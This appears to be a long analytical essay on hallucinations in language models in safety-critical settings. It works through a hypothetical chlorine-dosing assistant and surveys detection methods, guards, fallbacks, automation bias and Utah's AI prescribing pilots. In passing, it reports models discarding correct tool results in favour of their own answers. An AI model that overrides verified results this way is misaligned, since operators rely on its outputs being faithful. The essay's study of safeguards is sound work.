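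She notes that every self-driving service relies on remote human supervisors, and takes this as a warning about weapons. The same fact could equally support supervised use on roads, because a car in difficulty, unlike a missile in flight, can usually stop and wait for help. The chlorine assistant is more like the car, because the operator can normally leave the pump at its current setting while checking a doubtful recommendation.

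Cummings accepts that systems of this kind mature through exposure to the real world, and that simulation alone probably could not make generative AI ready for weapons. The hardest problem for the ban is therefore that it would delay the evidence needed to lift it. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations and physical test ranges for testing systems safely in difficult conditions. Test ranges would help, but they can include only the difficulties that somebody thought of, and her example of phantom braking came to light through data from public roads.

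Her position on AI in general is milder. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) calls for strict governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons "rather than outright bans", but still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for them. The two papers are compatible if the ban covers only generative AI, though the milder approach is harder to reconcile with a ban on generative AI in all safety-critical systems, including those that only advise.

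### The case for supervised or bounded use

The clinics in Nairobi are the best counterexample to a general ban. Clinical officers there made fewer errors with a tool that ran on GPT-4o, which is closely related to the model that Cummings criticises. Nobody could predict the tool's hallucinations, but the officers decided what to do and usually had time to think.

A ban that lasts until hallucinations are predictable also requires more than engineers ask of other components. Engineers rarely know when a particular relay will fail, so they estimate how often relays fail and add equipment that works when one does. But a language model's failure rate can change with the wording of a question or the state of a river, so Cummings has good reason to ask for models of the conditions that make hallucinations more likely. The plant's separate error rates for clear and muddy mornings would be a modest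 version of this.

The plant could measure the assistant's errors without giving it any authority. For a year, the assistant could receive the real logs and sensor readings and record its recommended doses, while operators worked as before without seeing them. Engineers would then compare its 18,250 recommendations with the doses that turned out to be right. This would provide the real-world exposure that Cummings considers essential without letting any errors affect the water. The trial would not show how operators respond to the assistant's advice, or how well the assistant performs when it has to deal with the results of its own earlier doses, so the plant would still have to monitor closely when people began to use it.

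Supervision by a language model needs testing as well. In Berman and colleagues' arm experiments, the trained controller did worse overall when a language model supervised it, because the model sometimes overrode good movements. The best models recovered most of the loss, and the strongest ones helped on tasks the controller could not do alone. Operators of a plant with a good conventional controller should therefore not assume that adding a language model will make it safer.

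Weapons are the hardest case for bounded use. The nearest equivalent to the plant's dose limiter is a no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Every target can be checked against the list without anyone having to predict a hallucination. But if the list and the targeting system draw on the same old records, both can miss a school that opened later. Cummings's argument is much stronger for weapons than for advisory tools in general, since there may be little time to check and a mistaken strike cannot be reversed.

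HFES wants the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport, unless the system meets certain conditions. Its developers must have shown through testing that it performs accurately where it will be used, detects and corrects unexpected behaviour, and helps its overseers notice and respond to errors. The system must also stay under the authority of human decision-makers, operate within safety constraints, and resist attack and manipulation.

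It must also show those people its current state, its goals, what it is about to do, how well it is performing and whether it can handle the situation ahead. A language model cannot do this just by describing itself, because a statement that it is performing well is also generated text and may be false. At the water plant, the display could instead show the chlorine level that a conventional predictor expects from the recommended dose, the level that the sensor later records, and the assistant's past error rate in similar weather.

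HFES's conditions set no maximum failure rate, which is a large gap. A developer could test a system carefully, find that it gives a wrong dose once in 1,000 recommendations and argue that it has met the testing requirement, even though the water plant could not accept that rate.

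## Reducing errors and limiting their effects

Suppose a year of testing shows that the chlorine assistant recommends a wrong dose once in every 1,000 cases, about 18 times more often than the plant can accept. The plant can try to reduce these errors, or it can stop them from doing harm. Language model developers work mostly on reducing errors, while safety engineers, who are used to building safe systems from unreliable parts, rely more on limiting the harm.

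### Giving the model documents

Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on memory. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and selects the ones that best match the question, such as a page of the plant's commissioning report.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval systems on a French-language civil code and the EU's data protection law, GDPR. The best system, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers about the civil code and 20% of those about GDPR. Only 1.5% of its individual claims about GDPR lacked support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each. The worst systems made at least one unsupported claim in nearly half their answers. An earlier study of legal research tools found errors in one in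 six answers, so even the best system did no better on GDPR.

The 8% may be too low. Das and colleagues also made a narrower count, of answers with a claim that contradicts the evidence. This count should give a lower figure, but it gave 16.6% for the civil code. The two counts probably compare the answers with different texts. GPT-5's share of answers with an unsupported claim also rose sharply, to 22% for the civil code and 36% for GDPR, when a search by meaning replaced the keyword search.

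Retrieving the wrong document can be worse than retrieving none. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026), an older model wrote reports on 100 chest X-rays. Adding reports from similar patients raised its score for clinical findings from 0.20 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect, but adding reports from clinically mismatched patients lowered it to 0.04. A water plant would run the same risk if the search returned the manual for another make of pump. Fraunhofer IKS notes that large collections may mix checked documents with outdated ones.

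Documents can also help to check an answer after a model has written it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), one model answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A second model compared each claim with current guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that the second model rejected. By the team's count, genuine errors in the final answers fell to 1.7%, roughly a tenth of the original level.

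The checker was less reliable than that result suggests. When people audited all 606 claims it rejected on the first pass, they found 284 hallucinations and 235 mistakes by the checker. The remaining rejections came from differences between guideline versions or sources. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Rewriting also introduced 17 new errors, about a third of the genuine errors in the final answers.

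An expert then reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, which gave an estimated miss rate of 3.2%. If each claim carries that risk independently, an answer with seven claims has about a one-in-five chance of containing a missed error. The 1.7% therefore probably leaves out many errors the checker missed.

### Calculators and live readings

A live measurement is more useful than a document for calculating a chlorine dose. The water uses up some of the chlorine (the demand), and the rest remains (the residual). If an instrument shows a demand of 1.8 mg/L and the plant wants a residual of 0.7 mg/L, the dose is 2.5 mg/L. Ordinary code can read the instrument and do the addition, so the model only has to explain the result.

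Engineers can write such a calculator themselves or let the model write code for each case. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 1,100 medical calculations. The team's calculators covered 22 of the 55 formulas. Given correct inputs, they solved all 440 covered cases and abstained on the other 660. When a language model had to find the inputs in patients' notes, the calculators still got about 97% of the covered cases right.

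A medium-sized open model that wrote its own code was wrong in 8.8% of all cases, even when given the formula and correct inputs. Typical errors were inventing a unit conversion and choosing the neighbouring row of a scoring table. The main drawback of the hand-written calculators is that they cover few formulas. This hardly matters to a plant that needs only one, but someone has to keep that formula up to date. The researchers had doubts about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the 55 medical formulas, and current guidelines had already replaced four.

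When a model uses a calculator, many of the remaining errors come from wrong inputs, as in the system that Zhong and colleagues built. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) likewise found that most errors were wrong values or categories when a case needed one calculator. When a case needed several, the most common error was choosing the wrong calculators.

A model can also discard a correct result. *Medmarks* (2026) describes models that called a tool, received the right value and submitted a different answer. Strong models, including Gemini 3 Pro, seemed too confident that they could work without the tool or replace its result. The plant can prevent this by having ordinary software display the calculated dose without passing it through the model.

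### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to respond "I don't know." Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested three training methods on small open models that answered factual questions from memory. After training, the models were wrong on 27% to 32% of the questions they answered, averaged over the tests. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studied models that search for information before answering. Training on examples of refusal reduced their errors from 47% to about 40% of the questions they answered. Both studies used hard questions, so their results don't predict the error rate at a water plant.

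An error rate among answered questions means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might be as accurate as the first if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

Training largely sets a model's coverage. When the researchers retrained models with different rewards for abstaining, coverage usually changed by less than five percentage points. A confidence threshold applied outside the model is easier to adjust, so the plant could set a strict one for questions about doses and a looser one for questions about spare parts. At the same coverage, a model trained only for accuracy and given an outside threshold had an average error rate of 26%, compared with 27% for the best of the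 three abstention methods. A threshold requires a measure of confidence, and researchers have developed several.

### Semantic entropy

The simplest measure comes from asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers, as Kalai and colleagues did. Semantic entropy extends this to several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe the steps. Software samples several answers to the same prompt with some randomness switched on, and groups those that mean the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

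$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose the assistant answers five times. Four answers recommend 2.5 mg/L in different words, and one recommends 1.5 mg/L. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$H = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50.$$

The entropy is zero if all five agree and $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, if they all recommend different doses. The plant could withhold any recommendation with an entropy above, say, 0.3.

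Grouping the answers is easy to get wrong. "Set the dose to 2.5 mg/L" and "Set the dose to 1.5 mg/L" share nearly all their words, so a program that groups texts by general similarity may put them together. A stricter program groups two answers only if each implies the other. For long answers, one entropy value for a whole paragraph doesn't show which claim is doubtful, so software has to split the paragraph into single facts and test each one separately.

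### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the assistant must choose from five doses between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L, and software can read the probability the model assigns to each. The plant takes 99 past cases for which it knows the right dose and scores each case as one minus the probability the model assigned to the right dose.

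To be right 90% of the time, the plant uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every dose with a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives 2.5 mg/L a probability of 55%, 2.0 mg/L 25% and every other dose less than 15%, the operator sees two doses and has to choose between them. In general, for $n$ past cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

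The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the 99 calibration cases, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Its score is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking, and in 90 of them the set includes the right dose. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, though poor ones lead to larger sets.

A flood could break that assumption, and so could a change in software settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated eight small models to produce sets of answers to multiple-choice questions that would include the right answer 90% of the time. They then ran the models at a fixed temperature and compression level. When calibration had used the same settings, the sets contained the right answer in 90.2% of cases. When it had used different settings, the average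 fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination reached 50.8%. The questions and the trained models had not changed. Other mismatches did less harm or made the sets too cautious. A plant that expects its settings to vary can calibrate under each one and use the most cautious threshold, though this makes the sets larger.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of mornings are muddy, a 90% guarantee can be met with sets that contain the right dose on 92% of clear mornings but only 52% of muddy ones. Strict targets also require a lot of data. To guarantee no more than one miss in 18,250, the plant would need at least 18,249 calibration cases. With fewer, the method can meet this guarantee only by including every dose in the set.

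### Probes of internal states

A probe estimates the chance of an error from the model's internal activity. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Engineers record hidden states for many answers that they have marked as right or wrong, and then fit a weight to each position in the list. For a new answer with hidden state $u$ and weights $w$, the estimated probability of a hallucination is

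$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot u}},$$

where $w \cdot u$ means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a total of two gives 88%. As *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) explains, a probe can read the hidden state before the model starts its answer or after it finishes. A warning before the answer could save the operator from seeing a doubtful dose at all.

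Probes distinguish wrong answers from right ones very well on some standard tests. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), they gave a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one over 99% of the time on one test and 90% to 93% of the time on the hardest.

As with automatic graders, false alarms become a problem when errors are rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of wrong doses and 10% of correct ones. If 18 of the assistant's 18,250 recommendations in a year are wrong, the probe flags about 16 of them, along with about 1,800 correct doses. Operators would see about five false alarms a day and one correct alarm about every three weeks.

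### Errors that the model repeats

All three methods work best when a wrong answer comes with some sign of doubt. Suppose the plant has changed the alarm limit on its chlorine sensor, but the model has learned the manufacturer's default. If asked five times, it gives the default each time, so the semantic entropy is zero. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, explains in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that repeated sampling measures how consistently a model responds, not whether its knowledge is reliable.

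Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the model always gives the default a probability of 97%, the prediction set may contain only the default, even when the default is wrong. The guarantee still holds because it allows misses in 10% of cases, but the operator gets no warning that a given case is one of them.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by sampling 15 extra answers to each question and calling an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same wrong thing. The table shows how often each detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one; guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

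| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe, new type of question | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| Probe, familiar type of question | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Probes of two models, familiar type | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Semantic entropy was often worse than guessing at detecting errors that a model repeated. Probes could still detect these errors to some extent, but they did less well when the questions differed from their training questions. This is a concern for a plant whose questions don't resemble any public dataset.

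Repeated errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a trial in which about 12% of one small model's hallucinations were identical across ten samples. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. A better model may therefore leave the plant with fewer errors, but a larger share of them may escape detection.

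An invented claim can also make later ones look certain. Once the assistant has falsely written that it rained overnight, a claim that the water is muddy follows naturally, and resampling from that point will mostly repeat it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one, and that these subsequent false claims were nearly four times as numerous. Resampling the whole answer from the beginning should be more likely to expose the invented rain.

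Adding a second model's hidden states helped because different models often repeat different errors. A larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that the first model consistently answered with the same wrong answer. A second model is therefore more useful than the similarity of training texts might suggest, but the overlap is still far too large for the plant to multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

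Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) suggest in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* that a model memorises stable errors from sparse or noisy evidence, which makes them more fragile than the facts it has learned. Their method adds small random changes to the numerical form of the question and measures how much these change the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights. In their tests, the method beat detectors based on entropy and internal states. But it might well miss a wrong default setting that ten manuals repeat, because the training text would support that error as well as it supports a fact.

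### Restricting the output and checking it

None of these methods has been shown to reduce the error rate to close to one in 18,250, so the plant also needs ways to make wrong answers harmless. It can start by limiting what the assistant can output.

The plant could let the model choose only from the five listed doses and "no recommendation". Ordinary software would reject anything else and write the explanation from a template, filling in the measured flow and demand. The assistant could then neither recommend 25 mg/L nor invent a rainstorm. Engineers could also review every possible mistake, as they can with a classifier. But the plant would lose much of what makes a language model attractive, including explanations suited to unusual conditions.

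A fixed format can also improve accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues removed their worked examples and their list of required inputs and permitted units, the share of correct answers fell from 87% to 79%. But a permitted answer can still be wrong, because the plant's list includes 1.5 mg/L whether or not the river is muddy.

A limiter checks the recommended dose. Suppose the plant permits doses from 1 to 4 mg/L. When the water is muddy and the demand is 1.8 mg/L, a second check could subtract the demand from the recommended dose and require a residual between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L.

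| Recommended dose | Predicted residual | Fixed limits | Check against demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mg/L (ten times too high) | 23.2 mg/L | Blocks | Blocks |
| 2.5 mg/L (correct) | 0.7 mg/L | Allows | Allows |
| 1.5 mg/L (too low) | None | Allows | Blocks |

The fixed limits block extreme doses but allow a wrong dose that falls within the allowed range. Tighter limits would catch more of these errors, but they would also block the right dose for a clear day. Limiting how fast the dose can change would prevent a sudden cut from 2.5 to 1.5 mg/L, but it would also delay the increase that the plant needs when a storm arrives.

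The check against demand catches the low dose because it uses information about the water, but it can fail if that information is wrong. If dirt on the instrument makes it show a demand of 0.8 mg/L, the check predicts a residual of 0.7 mg/L from the low dose and allows it. It also predicts a residual of 1.7 mg/L from the correct dose and blocks it. The plant therefore needs a separate instrument for the check and an alarm when the two instruments give conflicting readings.

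### A simple controller that can overrule the model

A stronger safeguard can change an AI system's output, such as a recommended dose, as well as reject it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI with simpler systems, which they call guards, that monitor it while it runs. The innermost guards may use some AI, but the outermost should be conventional equipment that engineers can analyse fully. The safety argument then depends very little on the AI. Engineers already treat commercial software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

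At the water plant, the guard could be a conventional controller that measures the residual and calculates a dose from a formula. While the predicted residual stays above 0.6 mg/L, the operator may use the assistant's recommendation. If it falls below that level, the controller takes over the pump and sets the dose itself. The controller should be able to raise the dose without waiting for the language model or its network connection.

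The timing of the measurement matters as much as the formula. If water spends two hours in the treatment tank and the only sensor is at the outlet, the controller detects a low dose two hours late. By then, at 10 million litres a day, the tank contains about 830,000 litres of under-dosed water. The controller needs a sensor near the start of the tank or a valve that can stop the water from leaving.

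A plant with a controller good enough to take over from the assistant may well not need the assistant for routine doses. The assistant is easier to justify if the controller is safe but wasteful, for example because it always adds more chlorine than necessary, or if the assistant can interpret notes that the controller can't. The plant should compare the benefit of the assistant with the cost of maintaining both.

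Guards are harder to build where danger is difficult to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to detect other vehicles, so it can miss the same things as the main system. They suggest reducing this risk with different kinds of sensors and software, and with several layers of protection. The water plant is a much easier case because a chlorine sensor doesn't need AI. The plant's 0.5 mg/L minimum also defines danger clearly, and a guard needs such a definition to recognise an error.

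### Falling back to manual operation

When a check fails, the system has to do something safe. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures, such as a failed train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones. Stopping a chlorine pump, however, leaves the water untreated. Keeping the pump at its last dose is not always safe either, because a storm may have made that dose too low.

The plant therefore has to plan its fallback in stages. If the assistant gives no answer or a check rejects its dose, the conventional controller takes over. If the controller's instruments disagree, an operator tests the water by hand and sets the pump from a printed table. If nobody can establish the right dose in time, the plant closes the outlet and supplies the town from its storage reservoir. The size of that reservoir determines how many hours the staff have to find the fault.

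The triggers also need testing. If the checks reject 1% of 50 recommendations a day, staff will switch to the fallback about every other day, and the plant needs enough people to do so safely. A trigger that almost never fires saves work, but it may miss a dose that is too low but looks plausible. Replaying data from past storms, with wrong doses added deliberately, would show whether the triggers fire too often or miss errors.

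The fallback must not depend on anything whose failure would also stop the assistant. A network failure could cut off the language model and blank the screens that show the river's condition, and a power cut could also stop the controller. An operator could still use the printed table and a hand-held test kit, provided the pump has its own emergency power and a manual dial.

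## Relying on people to catch errors

The plant's safety calculation assumed that operators would catch nine out of ten wrong doses. Many organisations rely on people in this way, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. But automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, can lead operators to approve a dose with little or no checking.

### What a reviewer needs

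The operator needs information that doesn't come from the assistant, such as the shift log itself, because the assistant's summary may have left something out.

Checking also takes time. At five minutes each, 50 recommendations a day would take someone more than four hours. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 17 minutes, but 20 seconds is only enough time to compare two numbers, not to read a night's log.

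The operator must know enough about water treatment to recognise a wrong dose, and must be free to refuse it. A manager who demands a written explanation for every refusal, but never for an acceptance, limits that freedom. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. The operator must also see errors often enough to keep looking for them, which happens less as the assistant improves.

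### Experiments with wrong advice

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and planted serious errors in the other group's suggestions.

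According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, the group that received errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the whole difference came from those three, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. Everyone had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it was not enough to stop the errors from lowering scores.

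A change to the interface did help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. One group in the trial first learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, then saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

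The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for the gain. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial. The three rating models had no particular reason to share those errors, but different models sometimes make the same error naturally.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a language model made on its own. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

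That is a clear benefit overall, but anyone who uses a person as a safeguard in a plant needs to know what happens when the model is wrong. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the physician also started with a wrong answer and never ended with the right one. The physicians' final answers were therefore wrong in 61 of the 92 cases, or about two-thirds.

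If the plant's operators missed two-thirds of wrong doses instead of one in ten, and nothing else changed, the expected interval between harmful events would fall from 1,000 years to about 150. The comparison is harsh, because the two-thirds figure comes from difficult examination-style questions and an operator can measure the water. But it shows how much the plant's safety depends on its operators' miss rate, which nobody has measured.

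By the same counts, the model's own accuracy was 87.5%. Physicians who used it were less accurate because they often kept a wrong answer when the model had the right one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two ways of combining 70 clinicians with AI, with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both worked better than conventional resources, but clinicians and AI working together were not automatically better than the AI alone.

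### What happens in real consultations

Most of these experiments used written cases, and doctors may take more care with a patient in front of them. The evidence from clinics is mixed. At the Nairobi clinics in 2024, the officers left the AI tool's potentially harmful advice out of their final notes in only 48 of 115 cases (about 42%).

A trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments was more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take these results as strong evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments.

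This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake. Their notes would also look the same if the chatbot had mostly agreed with them or if they had ignored it.

### Why wrong recommendations get through

Automation bias is much older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

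Researchers attribute much of this to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when mentally overloaded. Someone handling three alarms, for example, saves effort by trusting the source that is usually right. The tendency may apply to advice in general, not just advice from machines. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

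Fluent text probably makes errors harder to catch, though the studies covered by *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. A hurried colleague's note often has gaps or crossings-out that give the reader reason to be careful, but a language model's false sentence about the river looks the same as its true ones. The operator can check it only by finding the evidence, and people defer more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

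Rare errors are even harder to catch. In the experiments, errors appeared in half of the cases in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms, far more often than they should in a well-run plant. A chlorine assistant that meets its target gives one wrong dose a year. If five operators share the work, each will see a wrong dose about once in five years, after thousands of good recommendations. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust.

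Deferring to an assistant that is usually right may be reasonable. Suppose an operator working alone would choose the wrong chlorine dose once a month, while the assistant does so once a year. The two would disagree about 13 times a year, and the assistant would be right in 12 of those disagreements. An operator who noticed this would learn to defer every time, including the time the assistant was wrong. Operators need a way to check which dose is right when they disagree with the assistant, such as measuring the chlorine demand again. Telling them to be more sceptical won't solve the problem, because scepticism would usually lead them to the wrong dose.

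### Loss of skill

The mammogram results also suggest that a reviewer's skill matters. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Operators who learned to choose doses before the assistant was introduced may be good at spotting its mistakes, but they will retire, and their replacements may have chosen very few doses themselves.

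There is limited direct evidence that using language models erodes people's skills. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a model for answers may not learn to generate and rank possible diagnoses, but the warnings it cites come mostly from opinion pieces and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions more worrying research on office work, in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. Neither finding shows how quickly experienced operators lose their skills.

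If operators worked one shift in ten without the assistant, they would stay in practice for the day it failed, and the plant could track how often they chose a wrong dose. If they chose one wrong dose a month, the plant would need years to detect a small change in that rate. Having operators work through replayed cases from past storms would reveal a change much sooner.

### Designs that help reviewers

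Having people decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but does not eliminate it. Chanda's physicians always answered first, yet in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong, they abandoned their answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI that estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, experts dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times and a wrong judgement for the AI's correct one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

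Deciding first is still useful because it leaves a record. The plant's operator could enter a dose before the software displays the assistant's. If the two doses are close, the operator proceeds. If the operator enters 2.5 mg/L and the assistant recommends 1.5 mg/L, the software could request a new measurement before anyone changes the pump. This check adds little work when disagreements are rare, and it doesn't depend on the operator's confidence.

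Showing sources has more complicated effects. The table shows what the physicians in Chanda's study did when their first answer differed from the model's and one of the two answers was right.

| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

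The bottom right cell is the study's best evidence that review can work. When the physicians looked at the sources and found that none supported a wrong answer, they almost always resisted it. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, as in the cell beside it, they usually accepted the answer. The numbers are small. The physicians also judged the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

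The sources were also informative. When most reviewers of a question thought the sources supported the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The physicians were therefore right to pay attention to the sources, but they erred in treating apparent support as enough to show that an answer was correct.

This is a reason for the plant to attach a source to each claim instead of listing sources at the end. Ordinary software could display the log line behind a claim such as "the river has cleared" next to it, copied exactly and with its time. If no such line exists, the space stays empty, which an operator can see quickly. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, and an exact line from the log meets that condition better than another paragraph from the model.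 This display would not reveal an omission, however, because a missing sentence has no source to show.

Inserting known errors is the most direct way to find out whether operators are checking. Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Once a week, the plant's software could replace the assistant's recommendation with a wrong dose, record whether the operator accepts it, and reveal the test before anyone adjusts the pump. The wrong doses should be plausible, such as 1.5 mg/L on a muddy morning, because anyone would catch 25 mg/L.

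If operators missed five of 52 inserted errors in a year, their estimated miss rate would be just under 10%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 21%. This rough measurement would replace the plant's assumption. Operators would also see a wrong dose every week instead of every year, which should keep them looking. Too many tests, however, could teach them to distrust good recommendations.

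### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing how far a regulator can relax human review as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

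| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The system can move up a stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, causes no serious adverse events and gets the state's written approval. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

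In the first stage, the review can stop a bad prescription. In the second, it can only correct one, perhaps a week late. A correction that late may be acceptable for a skin cream but would be useless for chlorine that reaches the town within hours. By the third stage, the review mostly estimates an error rate, and only roughly. If 200 patients a month used the service and one prescription in 100 were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain a wrong one in only about 18% of months.

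The 95% threshold is also a weaker test if both physicians see the AI's choice first, even if they review the case independently of each other. Automation bias would then raise the agreement rate, and the system could advance partly because its reviewers had deferred to it. The test would be fairer if the physicians wrote their own prescriptions first. The first 100 patients also provide little evidence about the rate of serious harm, since even if none were seriously harmed, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

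The pilot may provide little evidence about language models. Nolla says that its system chooses among preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data, and cannot improvise. Athletech News reports that the company trained its technology on more than a million dermatology cases. As described, the system is closer to a classifier than a chatbot, and none of these accounts mentions a language model.

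In a second, more relevant Utah pilot, Doctronic renews existing prescriptions using a system based on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctors were still reviewing the system's work when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the first five months. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

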